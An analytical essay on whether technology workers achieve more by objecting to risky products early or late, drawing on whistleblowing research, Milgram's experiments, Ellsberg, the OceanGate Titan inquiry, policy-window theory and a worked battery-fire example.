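# When technology workers object to risky products: timing, influence and cost

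## Kinds of dissent and how to date them

Workplace dissent is a worker's objection, made inside the company or in public, to an employer's decision or product. Engineers and researchers at technology companies often see a product's dangers before customers or regulators do, and some of them tell a manager, the board or a journalist, or speak publicly when they leave. Their objections have concerned spacecraft, aircraft, social networks, self-driving cars and, in the last few years, artificial intelligence (AI).

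The timing of an objection seems like it should matter. Early on, the company can still change the product cheaply, but the evidence is thin and few people are listening. Later, there is more evidence, perhaps including injuries, but less harm left to prevent. Does an objection achieve more if it is made early than if it is made late?

The effects of early and late objections cannot be compared directly, because no worker can raise the same objection at two different times in otherwise identical companies. Comparing different objections can also mislead, because people who object late have often objected early without success. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) followed 868 cases from a British advice line and found that workers usually made two or even three attempts inside the organisation before going outside it, if they went outside at all.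 Late objections therefore tend to reach employers that have already refused at least once, so a comparison of success rates partly measures the difference between responsive and unresponsive companies.

### What counts as whistleblowing

An internal objection, the ordinary case, is a worker telling a manager that the product is unsafe. Internal escalation means taking that objection step by step to higher or more independent people inside the company, up to the board. A leak is the passing of confidential information to an outsider, usually a journalist and usually anonymously. AIWI, an organisation that documents whistleblowing in the AI industry, counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. An open letter is a public statement that several people sign, and it need not contain any secrets. Resignation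 in protest means leaving a job and publicly giving disagreement as the reason, so leaving quietly over the same disagreement does not count.

These labels overlap because they describe different features of an objection. "Escalation" describes the route it takes, "leak" describes what happens to information, and "resignation in protest" describes what happens to the job, so one person can do all three within a month.

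The meaning of "whistleblowing" is contested. Vandekerckhove and Phillips treat as standard a 1985 definition by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, under which current or former members of an organisation blow the whistle when they disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. This includes a report to the company's own board. Hunt and Ferrario (2022), in *A Review of How Whistleblowing is Studied in Software Engineering*, cite a narrower definition by the business ethicist Peter Jubb, which requires the disclosure to reach the public record and to go to an outside body that could put things right. They also cite a United Nations definition that covers internal channels, external oversight and sometimes the media. Their own definition, written for software, requires evidence that somebody has departed from accepted ethical, professional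 or technical standards.

Suppose a researcher resigns from an AI company and announces that the technology could kill a great many people, and that former colleagues say so among themselves. The researcher publishes no documents and gives away no secrets. This is clearly both public dissent and a resignation in protest. It is not escalation, and it is hard to call it a leak. Whether it is whistleblowing depends on the definition. One that *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes requires the release of "non-public information, as a moral protest". The researcher seems not to meet it, unless colleagues' private opinions count as non-public information, which they might, since outsiders may not have known that insiders were so worried. Under Near and Miceli's definition, it depends on whether building a lawful but dangerous product is an "immoral or illegitimate" practice, which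 is more or less what the researcher and the company disagree about. Jacob Coxon, who left the AI company Anthropic in 2026 in roughly this way, rejects the whistleblower label, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

A workable middle definition of whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. This includes warnings about products that break no law. A researcher who resigns in protest but only repeats what the field already discusses has dissented, but is not a whistleblower under this definition because they have disclosed nothing. The distinction matters in practice because the law tends to protect only particular kinds of disclosure.

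### Three clocks

The most obvious way to date an objection is by product stage: design, before launch, after launch, or after visible harm. The stage matters because changing a product usually costs more as the work proceeds. Stages are less distinct for software than for bridges. A company that releases a new AI model every few months is always both after one launch and before another, so an objection to the current model may come early enough to influence the next.

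Promptness is separate from timing in a product's history, because a worker can speak up within a week of learning about a danger and still be years late. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) compiled details of 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries and found that at least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But in most of the cases the wrongdoing was a continuing practice, and where its end date was available, it had typically lasted about three years.

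The second measure is employment stage, meaning whether the objector is still employed, is leaving or has already left. It determines what the objector can see, whom they can reach and what the employer can do to them. At least 77 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported while they still had the job.

The third clock tracks whether the public already cares about the danger. It comes from the economist Anthony Downs (1972), who argued that public attention to a social problem passes through five stages, almost always in the same order. In the "pre-problem stage", some experts are alarmed but the public is not, although conditions are usually worse then than after the public takes an interest. Then some dramatic event brings on "alarmed discovery". The distinction between warning before this discovery and warning after it applies well enough to new technology,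 though Downs's claim about conditions may not. He had problems such as poverty and racism in mind, and the dangers of a new technology can grow along with the alarm.

Some evidence suggests that this third clock matters to governments. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested Downs's idea on the United States, found that changes in government organisation peaked during or just after the peak of public concern about an issue. That is a correlation, and a single disaster could drive both the concern and the reorganisation. An objector also cannot read this clock very well at the time, though it is easy to identify afterwards the month in which the public became concerned.

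The same objection can be early by one measure and late by another, as an invented case shows. An engineer leaves a company that makes a companion chatbot for children. A month later she publishes an essay opposing the chatbot's successor, which the company is still designing. Newspapers have been reporting on children harmed by such chatbots for a year. By product stage, she is very early. By employment stage, she is late, and she can no longer object in design meetings. She is also late by public concern, which may help her, since editors now want the essay.

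Suppose she had also raised the same worry with her manager eighteen months before, and with the head of safety six months after that. Her objection would have three dates, and a historian who recorded only the essay would classify her as having spoken after leaving. Histories like hers are normal, judging by what Vandekerckhove and Phillips found on the advice line.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

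*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the usual starting point for explaining why a company would give way. It examines what customers and members do when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, persuading and organising, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists voice, and Hirschman wanted to know how the two interact. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and makes them more likely to speak up.

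Easy exit can weaken voice in an organisation, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would have complained the loudest. But where nobody can leave, managers have little reason to act on complaints. Voice is therefore strongest when members could credibly leave but have not yet done so. Loyalty helps by keeping them in that position for a while.

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach turned this into a game-theoretic model in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*. In his model, everyone loses something when members leave, and leaders can prevent exit by choosing a different policy. Members also have to give something up to gain voice, meaning a say in setting the policy, but voice gets them a share of the benefit when nobody leaves.

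For example, suppose a researcher dislikes a planned launch as much as she would dislike losing $300,000, and quitting would cost her $200,000. She will quit unless managers soften the plan by an amount worth slightly more than $100,000 to her. If that concession costs the company about the same amount, and replacing her would cost $1 million, the company is nearly $900,000 better off making the concession. The threat of exit alone gets her only that concession. With a real say in the decision, she can also bargain for part of the $900,000, in the form of further changes to the launch. If quitting would cost her $400,000, however, she would stay even if the plan didn't change, and managers who knew this would not need to offer her anything.

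So the force of an internal objection depends on how much the company would lose if the worker left and how much the worker would lose, both of which change over a career. In Hirschman's scheme, resignation in protest is unusual because it combines exit and voice. Once workers have resigned, they can no longer threaten to leave, so they have to influence people other than the managers who once feared losing them.

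### Four levels of influence

An objection can succeed in at least four ways. It may win attention, such as news coverage or a hearing in parliament. It may change a company's decision about, for example, a launch date or a safety test. It may change a rule that binds the whole industry. Or it may prevent people from being hurt.

An objection that reaches one level may not reach the next. A warning can get a week of newspaper coverage without delaying the launch, and a new rule can be useless. An objection can also skip levels. A private objection that gets a fault repaired before launch prevents harm without publicity, but ranking objections by press coverage would give it a score of zero. Measuring influence by attention also distorts the question of timing, because it overrates objections made when the public is already worried.

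Accounts of famous cases tend to stop at the second or third level. The Whistleblowing International Network's *AIWI Publishes AI & Tech Whistleblower Case Studies* (2026) credits one insider's testimony with shaping the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and another's safety reports with contributing to the recall of 2 million vehicles. These are large effects if the attributions hold. To check the first claim, one would need to know what legislators would have passed without the testimony. Estimating the harm the recall prevented would require knowing how many crashes the recalled vehicles would otherwise have had.

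Researchers on whistleblowing use a stricter test than whether an objection gets attention. In 1995, Near and Miceli defined whistleblowing as effective to the extent that the wrongful practice ends at least partly because of it and "within a reasonable time frame", a definition that Vandekerckhove and Phillips adopt. Both conditions are sensible but hard to apply. Showing that whistleblowing helped end a practice requires a comparison with what would have happened if the person had kept quiet. What counts as a reasonable time depends on the product. Three years may be quick for a pension fraud but too late for an AI model that its maker will replace within months.

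### Missing cases

The difficulty of comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise is the counterfactual problem, and it is worst at the fourth level. If an engineer persuades a company to fit a second sensor and no aircraft crashes, there is no wreckage to examine and no inquiry to take evidence, whereas a warning that is ignored before a disaster is usually well documented. The engineer cannot prove that the second sensor was needed, and the company has good reason to remember the change as its own good practice.

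Silence is nearly as hard to detect. Hunt and Ferrario note that nobody at Volkswagen publicly raised concerns about the software that cheated emissions tests until outside testing exposed it in 2015. We know about that silence only because of the testing.

The cases available for study are a biased sample, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that theirs is too. They chose their 30 cases at random, but from public lists of notable whistleblowers, nearly all of whom had got someone to listen. Reports that changed nothing rarely become public, and neither does wrongdoing that no one reported. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by comparing each whistleblower's first step with the last, and by noting colleagues who knew and kept quiet. Only 13 per cent of their whistleblowers sought anonymity, which they attribute largely to the sampling, since an anonymous source makes a poorer story.

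Comparing their sample with surveys of Australian public-sector workers gives a rougher indication of how far fame may distort the picture. Half of the first reports in their sample, and at least 83 per cent of the last, went to someone outside the organisation. In the surveys, which Vandekerckhove and Phillips review, 97 per cent of whistleblowing began inside the organisation and 90 per cent stayed there. The two populations differ in more than fame, so the gap can't be attributed to fame alone. In both, people move towards more independent listeners as they continue to report.

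The bias affects the question of timing in a fairly predictable way. Early objections drop out of view when no failure follows, whether because the objection worked or because it was mistaken. The cases that remain are early warnings that managers ignored before a catastrophe and late, dramatic public disclosures. These cases don't show that objectors are nearly always right or that companies hardly ever listen to them in private, though someone who learned about dissent only from them would conclude both.

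Surveys of ordinary workers include dissenters who will rarely appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Hunt and Ferrario report a 2019 survey in which the polling firm Ipsos MORI questioned about a thousand computing professionals in Britain. About 28 per cent had witnessed decisions about a technology that could have bad consequences for people or society. Of these, 51 per cent raised it with a colleague, 47 per cent with a manager or the personnel department and 29 per cent with an external body; 18 per cent left the company and 10 per cent did nothing (people could give more than one answer).

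Such figures count actions, so evidence of their effects has to come from individual cases. A dated paper trail is probably the best substitute for knowing what managers would have done without an objection. If they planned on Monday to launch a product, read an objection on Tuesday and postponed the launch on Wednesday, citing the objection, it very likely influenced their decision. Companies seldom publish such records unless a court or an official inquiry makes them, usually after the harm has happened.

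## The case for objecting early, while the product can still be changed

The usual argument for objecting early is that changing a product costs more as its release approaches, and that people who have gone along with the early steps of a project find it harder to refuse the later ones. On this view, a worker who sees a danger should object clearly before either the company or the worker has committed to the product.

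Workers can object early without going public, and will usually take the objection to a manager. But the argument for objecting early rests on the assumption that they already know enough to object, and most of its problems come from that assumption.

### Why changes get dearer

The best-known account of how technologies become harder to change is by David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied how societies control new technologies. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it will need. Once the need is obvious, change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). In one of his examples, it would have been easy in 1908 to alter the car's design or the way people used it, but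 nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole cities depended on driving.

Technologies become hard to change in this way partly because other things come to depend on them, and partly because large systems take years to replace. Competition adds to the difficulty, since a firm that stops to redesign may lose its customers. A single product similarly becomes harder to change once the company has taken deposits and announced a release date, because a redesign then brings refunds and embarrassment.

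This only partly supports objecting early, because the other half of the dilemma is that early objectors don't yet know what effects the technology will have. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes young technologies as still changing, with effects that appear only once people have built them into products and used those products widely. Collingridge recommended making decisions that society could later reverse, rather than trying harder to predict harm.

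His remedy suggests a kind of early objection that needs less foresight. An AI company can withdraw a model that it runs only on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't recall the copies. A researcher can object to publishing the weights because it can't be undone, without predicting what anyone will do with the model.

The dilemma also describes what society knows, and employees sometimes know more, though how much more depends on the danger. An engineer designing a social network's feed has little special insight into how it will affect teenagers over ten years, but one who shines a torch on a badly made part can see the fault before anyone outside the building knows that the part exists. That engineer has good evidence while the product is still fairly easy to change, so the dilemma mostly goes away.

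Public authorities are slow to act even when the evidence is good. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on hazards that people warned about long before anyone acted. The first, from 2001, drew twelve lessons from cases going back to 1896, and the second added twenty case studies, including leaded petrol, tobacco and the pesticide DDT. In one case from the first volume, a British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type still in use until 1999. The agency argues in the second volume's concluding chapter that since 2001 the world has become faster at adopting technology and slower at making policy about complex problems.

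The agency picked cases in which the warning was right and the response was late, so the volumes can't show how often warnings are right or responses are late. Whether an earlier warning would have brought earlier action also depends on what caused the delay. If an authority takes ten years to respond to any warning, a warning ten years earlier brings action ten years sooner, but if it responds only when people are visibly ill, an earlier warning just makes the delay longer. Asbestos seems closer to the second pattern, at least for its first few decades.

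### Going along with the early steps

The evidence about later refusal comes largely from a laboratory. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give a "learner" an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time, from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, in *Meta-Milgram* and found that 43.6 per cent continued to 450 volts. The experiment interests people who worry about projects that become dangerous gradually because each switch added only 15 volts.

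Andre Modigliani and François Rochat (1995) studied sound recordings of a version of Milgram's obedience experiment that he ran in an office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, away from the prestige of Yale University. The earlier a participant began to resist noticeably, the more likely he was to eventually refuse to continue.

Much of the objecting still ended in compliance, though. The sociologist Matthew Hollander transcribed recordings of 117 participants and, according to The Psychologist, identified six ways they resisted. Participants who obeyed to the end had also used some of these, but those who eventually refused had used more, according to a news report from his university, UW–Madison.

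The most precise finding about timing comes from *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008), which pooled eight of the experiments and found that participants in every one were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. Experiments with more refusals at 150 volts had less obedience overall, which was not true of refusals at any other voltage. The learner's growing expressions of pain later on were not associated with disobedience. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) reports that 79 per cent of the participants who went past 150 volts continued to the end. Burger therefore ran a more humane version with seventy adults, stopping each session at 150 volts, and found obedience only slightly below Milgram's.

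Two explanations could account for the 79 per cent. Going along with one step may make the next harder to refuse, or the people most inclined to refuse may leave at 150 volts, so that those who remain are more obedient even if pressing the switch has changed nobody. Both explanations also fit the Bridgeport recordings, since people who resist early may be people who would have refused anyway. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to assign some participants at random to object early.

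Packer's result also only partly supports the case for early objection, because participants who stopped at 150 volts had already given ten shocks. They seem to have stopped because the learner had withdrawn his consent, which gave them a new reason to stop. More of the same pain did not give participants another. For a worker, this would suggest paying special attention to the first definite sign of danger, such as a failed test that managers decide to ignore. That sign may come well after the project begins.

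Some historical evidence suggests that an early refusal makes later ones easier. A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes French villagers who sheltered Jews during the Second World War and continued until the war ended, sustained partly by their own first acts of resistance. They also had their pastors, their neighbours and the memory of persecuted ancestors, so it's hard to tell how much the first acts contributed.

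Milgram's experiment resembles a job in that a person in authority keeps asking for one more small step, but most other conditions differ. His participants dealt with a stranger they would never see again and kept their small payment whatever they did. A worker who refuses risks a salary and the goodwill of colleagues, which should make refusal harder. But a worker can also go home, think about it, ask a friend and object again next week, while Milgram's participants had to decide on the spot as a man shouted through the wall.

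The largest difference is that a participant who refused always ended the shocks, whereas a company can give the same task to somebody else. The Milgram studies therefore provide no evidence about whether a company will listen, though I think they give modest support to the idea that a worker who keeps quiet now will find it harder to speak later.

### Ellsberg's advice not to wait

Daniel Ellsberg is probably the most famous insider to say he spoke too late. In 1964 and 1965 he was special assistant to an assistant secretary at the Pentagon. In 1971 he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a top-secret study of how American governments made decisions about Vietnam.

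Ellsberg (2011) wrote that the documents in his safe in August 1964 disproved the government's account of an unprovoked attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Congress relied on that account when it passed the resolution authorising force. By September he also had a drawer full of papers showing that President Johnson, who was campaigning on a promise of "no wider war", intended to escalate. He recalled that releasing them "didn't even occur to me". He gave the Tonkin evidence to a Senate committee in 1969. Wayne Morse, one of the two senators who had voted against the resolution, told him that with the same evidence in 1964, the resolution would never have left committee.

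Ellsberg told officials who could see another disaster coming, "Don't make my mistake. Don't do what I did." He urged them to take documents to Congress and the press before the bombs fell. He thought disclosure could have averted the Vietnam War only while the papers were current, and that releasing them even two years after the decision to escalate would have been too late.

Morse's estimate is an uncheckable guess, made in hindsight by someone who had opposed the war from the start. Ellsberg is more careful, claiming only that the war "might well have been averted". But even if both were right, Ellsberg's position in 1964 was unusual because he was early and also had proof, in documents showing that officials were lying about past events and existing plans. A worker who fears what a product will do next year rarely has comparable evidence.

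*Daniel Ellsberg on Whistleblowing* (Whistleblowers Blog, 2018) reports that Ellsberg recommended staying in a job long enough to collect enough evidence. Overall, his advice seems to be that an insider should gather proof and then speak out without delay.

### OceanGate

The American company OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. One of its managers warned the company about the vessel more than five years before the disaster that destroyed it. An official inquiry has since dated nearly every step in the case.

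David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, was OceanGate's director of marine operations. He told BBC News' *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower* that he began asking questions in the summer of 2016, when the company stopped working with a University of Washington laboratory and took over Titan's design and construction. The hull was to be made of carbon fibre, which no deep-diving submersible had used before. When the hull arrived, he saw gaps in the material and layers coming apart. He also learned that no independent body would certify the vessel.

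The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes what followed. On 18 January 2018 Lochridge submitted an inspection report listing 26 components needing correction or further attention, and advised against using the submersible in trials until the company had dealt with them. In a two-hour meeting the next day, he argued to Stockton Rush, the chief executive, that the hull needed more testing. OceanGate fired him on 23 January, citing an "impasse" over the hull.

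On 6 February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, that OceanGate had punished him for raising safety concerns. An OSHA investigator emailed the Coast Guard about the complaint on 26 February, but forensic examiners later determined that the intended recipient, an official who had previously handled such cases, never received the email. OceanGate sued Lochridge on 25 June. OSHA had a backlog and never began its investigation. On 12 December Rush piloted *Titan* alone to a depth of 3,939 metres. Lochridge, worn out by the legal fight, withdrew his complaint the next day.

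In the spring of 2019 another manager, the director of engineering, refused Rush's request to approve that year's *Titanic* dives because the hull was flexing too much and its alarms suggested structural trouble. Rush had to schedule more test dives. On 29 May, before one of them, a pilot with a torch found a crack in the hull. OceanGate fired the director of engineering in July and later replaced the hull. *Titan* began carrying passengers to the wreck in 2021. On 18 June 2023 it imploded on the way down, killing Rush and the four other people on board.

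Lochridge failed even though he did not object especially early in the product's development. The company finished assembling *Titan* in the month he wrote his report, customers had already paid deposits, and the first expedition was due that June. Changing course would probably have been easier in 2016, but his questions met resistance then too. He also had evidence, having seen the faults himself, and the hull in question cracked sixteen months later.

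People who objected at other times mostly did no better. According to a section of the inquiry's report reprinted in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, a Coast Guard reservist employed by OceanGate warned the company in 2017 that it was breaking the rules, and Rush responded with hostility. In 2022 a contractor raised several concerns, including passengers' accounts of a loud bang inside the submersible, and OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended. The director of engineering in 2019 was the exception. He had data from a year of dives, more than Lochridge had, and Rush wanted his approval. We can't tell from one case whether the data or Rush's wish for his approval mattered more, but objecting later did not by itself help the contractor.

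Lochridge's warning also needed somebody outside the company to act on it, and nobody did. US Coast Guard investigators called the lack of a timely OSHA investigation and the poor communication between the two agencies a "missed opportunity". They wrote that earlier intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its *Titanic* plans. OSHA disputes the criticism, and a spokesperson told BBC News that its programme protects workers from retaliation and that only the Coast Guard had jurisdiction over the vessel's safety. That is a fair description of the system, but this split in responsibility was a flaw. Lochridge had complained to an agency that could consider his dismissal but not the hull, and a single email was supposed to connect him with the people who could. He confirmed to the inquiry that he never approached the Coast Guard directly about the hull.

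The Coast Guard might not have stopped OceanGate even if the email had arrived. The inquiry found that the rules for novel submersibles were weak, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* also identified deficiencies in oversight and standards. But the American investigators listed rules that they believed OceanGate had broken, including one that required a certificate of inspection to carry paying passengers. An attentive official could at least have asked about that certificate before 2021.

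It is also unclear how directly the 2018 warning applied to the 2023 disaster. Lochridge inspected the first hull and listed its faults, but five people died when its replacement imploded. However, he had also objected to inadequate testing and the lack of outside certification, and OceanGate repeated both failings with the new hull.

On balance, the authorities' failure to act explains more than the date of the warning does. Lochridge spoke up in early 2018, which gave them more than five years to act, longer than a later objector could have given them. But OceanGate fired him, and a company that fires its early objectors has fewer people left to object later, when the evidence is stronger. The investigators noted that by 2023 OceanGate had lost the senior managers who might have challenged Rush, including a director of engineering.

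### When the warning is wrong

OceanGate is a favourable example for advocates of early objection because Lochridge was right. Early warnings rest on weaker evidence than late ones, so more of them should turn out to be wrong. Each mistaken warning can delay a useful product and damage the objector's credibility.

Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume, examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They found only four in which a government had acted against a risk that later proved not to justify the action: an American swine flu vaccination campaign, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or governments had never regulated it. According to Irish Environment's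 review, the volume argues that people still believe false alarms are common because industries have worked to create doubt about the science and companies often assess the risks of technologies in which they have a stake.

The chapter is good evidence against the claim that precaution regularly produces needless regulation, though it appeared in a publication meant to encourage precaution. But its figure of four out of 88 is not an error rate for early warnings, because the sample came from the critics' own examples and the count of false alarms includes only those on which a government acted. If an engineer warns that a part will fail, the company ignores the warning and the part holds for thirty years, the case isn't counted, because no regulator made a mistake. Most mistaken objections by workers are presumably like that.

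An early objection can ask for something that does little harm if the objector is mistaken. Lochridge wanted OceanGate to test the hull and fix the parts on his list before anyone dived in the submersible. If the hull had been sound, the tests would have shown it, and the company would have lost some money and perhaps the 2018 season. In May, OceanGate postponed that year's expedition to 2019 anyway and blamed the weather.

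Objecting early works best when a test can check the worker's concern. A pressure chamber can reveal a weak hull in days, but no comparable test can establish what a social network will do to its users over a decade, or how an AI model that nobody has trained yet will behave. A worker with a concern that can't be tested can still ask the company to keep its decisions reversible. If the company refuses, the worker has to either object on weak evidence or wait for stronger evidence.

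## The case for waiting for evidence or attention

An objection changes a product only if someone believes it and someone is ready to act on it, and both usually become more likely with time. At the design stage, a worker may have little more than a suspicion, and hardly anyone outside the company has heard of the product. Two years later there may be test results, customer complaints and a regulator willing to listen. Advocates of waiting can accept Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology gets harder to change as its effects get easier to see. They would add that even when a change is easy to make, a worker still has to persuade someone to make it.

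A failed objection can also leave the worker worse off than silence would have. *Don't blow the whistle!*, a critique of laws meant to protect whistleblowers, argues that openly reporting wrongdoing to people in authority is usually disastrous for the whistleblower and does little to stop the wrongdoing. It recommends other routes, especially leaking, and does not argue for delay. But if most open objections fail and a worker can risk only one, she has good reason to wait until it is most likely to work.

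Waiting for evidence and waiting for attention need separate defences. A worker who waits for evidence expects to find out whether the danger is real, while one who waits for attention already thinks it is and expects other people to become more willing to listen.

### Gathering evidence first

Tom Tripp, a management professor at Washington State University, is a prominent defender of holding back. He co-wrote *When something is not right* (2019), a review article arguing that management scholars have a "limited and biased view of silence". In its model, employees see something, judge it and then act, so someone who says nothing while still judging has not necessarily accepted what is going on.

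According to Washington State University's *Silence can be golden for whistleblowers*, the quiet period gives a worker time to gather facts, check them and find allies, and lowers the risk of retaliation. Tripp notes that people have often heard only gossip, or one side of a complicated story. Ellenbecker reports in *Whistleblowers should wait, paper says* that Tripp also worries about false alarms, since what looks suspicious may turn out to be nothing.

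Tripp's example is the American official who in 2019 reported President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The official apparently had no first-hand knowledge of the call and took three weeks to file a complaint. Tripp thinks the official spent that time collecting information, and that this made the complaint more credible and helped get it published. That is plausible, though nobody can know how an earlier complaint would have fared.

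Three weeks is also a short time in the life of most products. The example supports pausing to check something specific, and Tripp does not seem to want much more than that. He told the university that he was not advocating inaction, and that people should slow down "unless your office is literally on fire".

Tripp treats Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case of harmful silence. Employees raised concerns about the software that cheated the tests, supervisors asked them to carry on, and some people destroyed evidence. Anyone who understood the software already knew what was wrong, so waiting could not have improved their case much, and it gave others time to destroy the evidence. Waiting for more evidence makes sense only while it could change what the worker has to say. That point may come quickly for a part that a laboratory can test, but Tripp's argument gives much less guidance about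 products whose effects build up slowly.

### Choosing the moment inside a company

Tripp and his co-authors drew on earlier studies, while Parke, Tangirala and colleagues (2022) collected new data for *How strategic silence enables employee voice to be valued and rewarded*. Strategic silence is their term for deliberately holding back an idea or concern until a better time. They first gathered real examples in a qualitative study. They then tested their theory in two field studies, which combined surveys from more than one source, and in an online experiment whose plan they had registered beforehand.

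Knowledge at Wharton's *How strategic silence helps employees* explains that employees who are good at choosing when to speak up consider whether the issue is relevant to their manager's goals. They also consider whether they are ready to raise it or still need more data or a solution, and they wait until the manager is neither too busy nor in a bad mood. Managers placed more value on what these employees eventually said and gave them better performance ratings.

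The experiment matters because the surveys alone could not rule out that able employees choose their moments well and also earn good ratings for other reasons. But the studies measured only what managers thought of the employee and the suggestion, not whether anyone fixed the problem. Michael Parke, the lead author, told Knowledge at Wharton that he did not yet know whether strategic silence also helps the organisation, or delays solutions and costs it more in the end.

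Other research on timing favours speaking early. Nieberle and Fladerer's *Voice Echoes* (2025) reviews 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up. It cites work showing that co-workers consider a suggestion more constructive when it comes earlier, and that people who speak while a team is still generating ideas seem more influential than those who speak once it is carrying them out. Part of this evidence comes from three laboratory studies in *Effects of message, source, and context on evaluations of employee voice behavior* (2012), which varied when a person spoke up, among other things. The participants were students asked to imagine themselves as new employees, so Nieberle and Fladerer suspect the results reflect colleagues' reactions more than managers'.

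These findings can be reconciled, because an employee can wait a few days until the manager has time and the test data are in, and still speak before the team commits to a plan. Parke's three considerations mostly concern short delays like this, and offer little support for keeping quiet until after the launch.

It is also unclear how far any of this applies to warnings about danger. Researchers distinguish suggestions for doing something better from concerns about harm, and Nieberle and Fladerer found that concerns have been studied less and received less favorably. Managers are also more willing to back important suggestions that take little effort to carry out. A safety objection probably fits that description best at the design stage, before fixing the problem requires a recall.

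Waiting may help a newcomer more than a senior engineer. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, summarises studies in which managers responded better to employees with more expertise, credibility or status. A new engineer might gain all three in a year. In the meantime, though, she could tell an experienced colleague, who could raise the objection for her.

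### Policy windows

Outside the company, the usual argument for waiting comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people in and around the federal government about health and transport policy over several years in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why officials suddenly took an idea seriously after it had circulated for years.

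Kingdon argued that three "streams" run through government more or less independently. The first is problems that officials have noticed, perhaps because of an accident or a worrying statistic. The second is proposals, which specialists draft and revise whether or not anybody is asking for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of staff and the national mood. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide, and somebody who has been pushing the proposal can join the three.

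Some policy windows open on schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal, and others follow a disaster or an election. They tend to close quickly. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, or may try to act, fail and move on. Sometimes the public loses interest, or nobody has a proposal ready.

Suppose an engineer writes to a regulator recommending a fire test for home batteries. In a quiet year, an official files the letter. If it arrives the week after a battery fire killed a family and the minister promised to do something, the same letter may become the basis of a rule, particularly if it describes a test that laboratories can already run. Downs's attention cycle predicts the sudden interest. Kingdon's account also explains why so much public alarm leads to no new rule, since alarm provides only one, or perhaps two, of the three things a new rule needs.

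Kingdon's study supports waiting less than it first appears to. Before their window opened, many of the successful advocates had spent years circulating drafts and getting specialists used to their ideas, which he called "softening up". An engineer who first mentions her fire test after a disaster will be competing with people who have had their proposals ready for a decade.

A worker who waits for officials to pay attention can't tell whether they will do so next month or in ten years, or whether she will still have the job by then. Their attention also depends partly on insiders, because a disclosure can itself make officials notice a problem. If every worker waits for somebody else to attract attention, no one will.

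Companies have their own times when an objection is more likely to get attention, such as budget rounds, launch reviews and board meetings. Because these are scheduled, a worker loses little by waiting for one and knows when the wait will end.

### Reversibility against credibility: a worked example

How long a worker should wait depends on how quickly the harm becomes unavoidable and how quickly people become willing to act. In an invented example, an engineer at a home battery company thinks a fault in the cells will cause fires. If nobody acts, the batteries will injure 1,000 people over their lifetime. The value of an objection is the share of that harm that is still avoidable, multiplied by the chance that somebody acts on the objection.

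| When she objects | Harm still avoidable | Chance that somebody acts | Value | Injuries prevented on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 45 |
| Before launch | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 90 |
| After the first fire | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 150 |
| After mass harm | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 80 |

At the design stage, the company could choose different cells and avoid nearly all the harm, but the engineer has only a hunch. Just before launch, the factory is already running, but the company could still limit how fast the batteries charge, which would prevent some fires. After the first fire, most of the batteries are in people's homes, and a recall would reach only some owners. But managers are now much more likely to listen, and this turns out to be the best time to object.

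Waiting is worthwhile when the chance of action grows by a larger factor than the avoidable harm shrinks. Between launch and the first fire, the avoidable harm halves but the chance of action more than triples, so waiting helps. Between the first fire and mass harm, the avoidable harm falls by two thirds and the chance of action rises only from 0.5 to 0.8, so a worker who waits for mass harm has waited too long.

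Better early evidence reverses the result. Suppose that before launch she charges twenty batteries in a laboratory and three catch fire. If this raises the chance of action from 0.15 to 0.4, objecting before launch prevents 240 injuries on average, compared with 150 if she waits for a customer's house to burn. Any chance above 0.25 would make objecting before launch better than waiting. At the design stage, where more of the harm is avoidable, she would need a chance of only about 0.17, although that is more than three times her chance with only a hunch.

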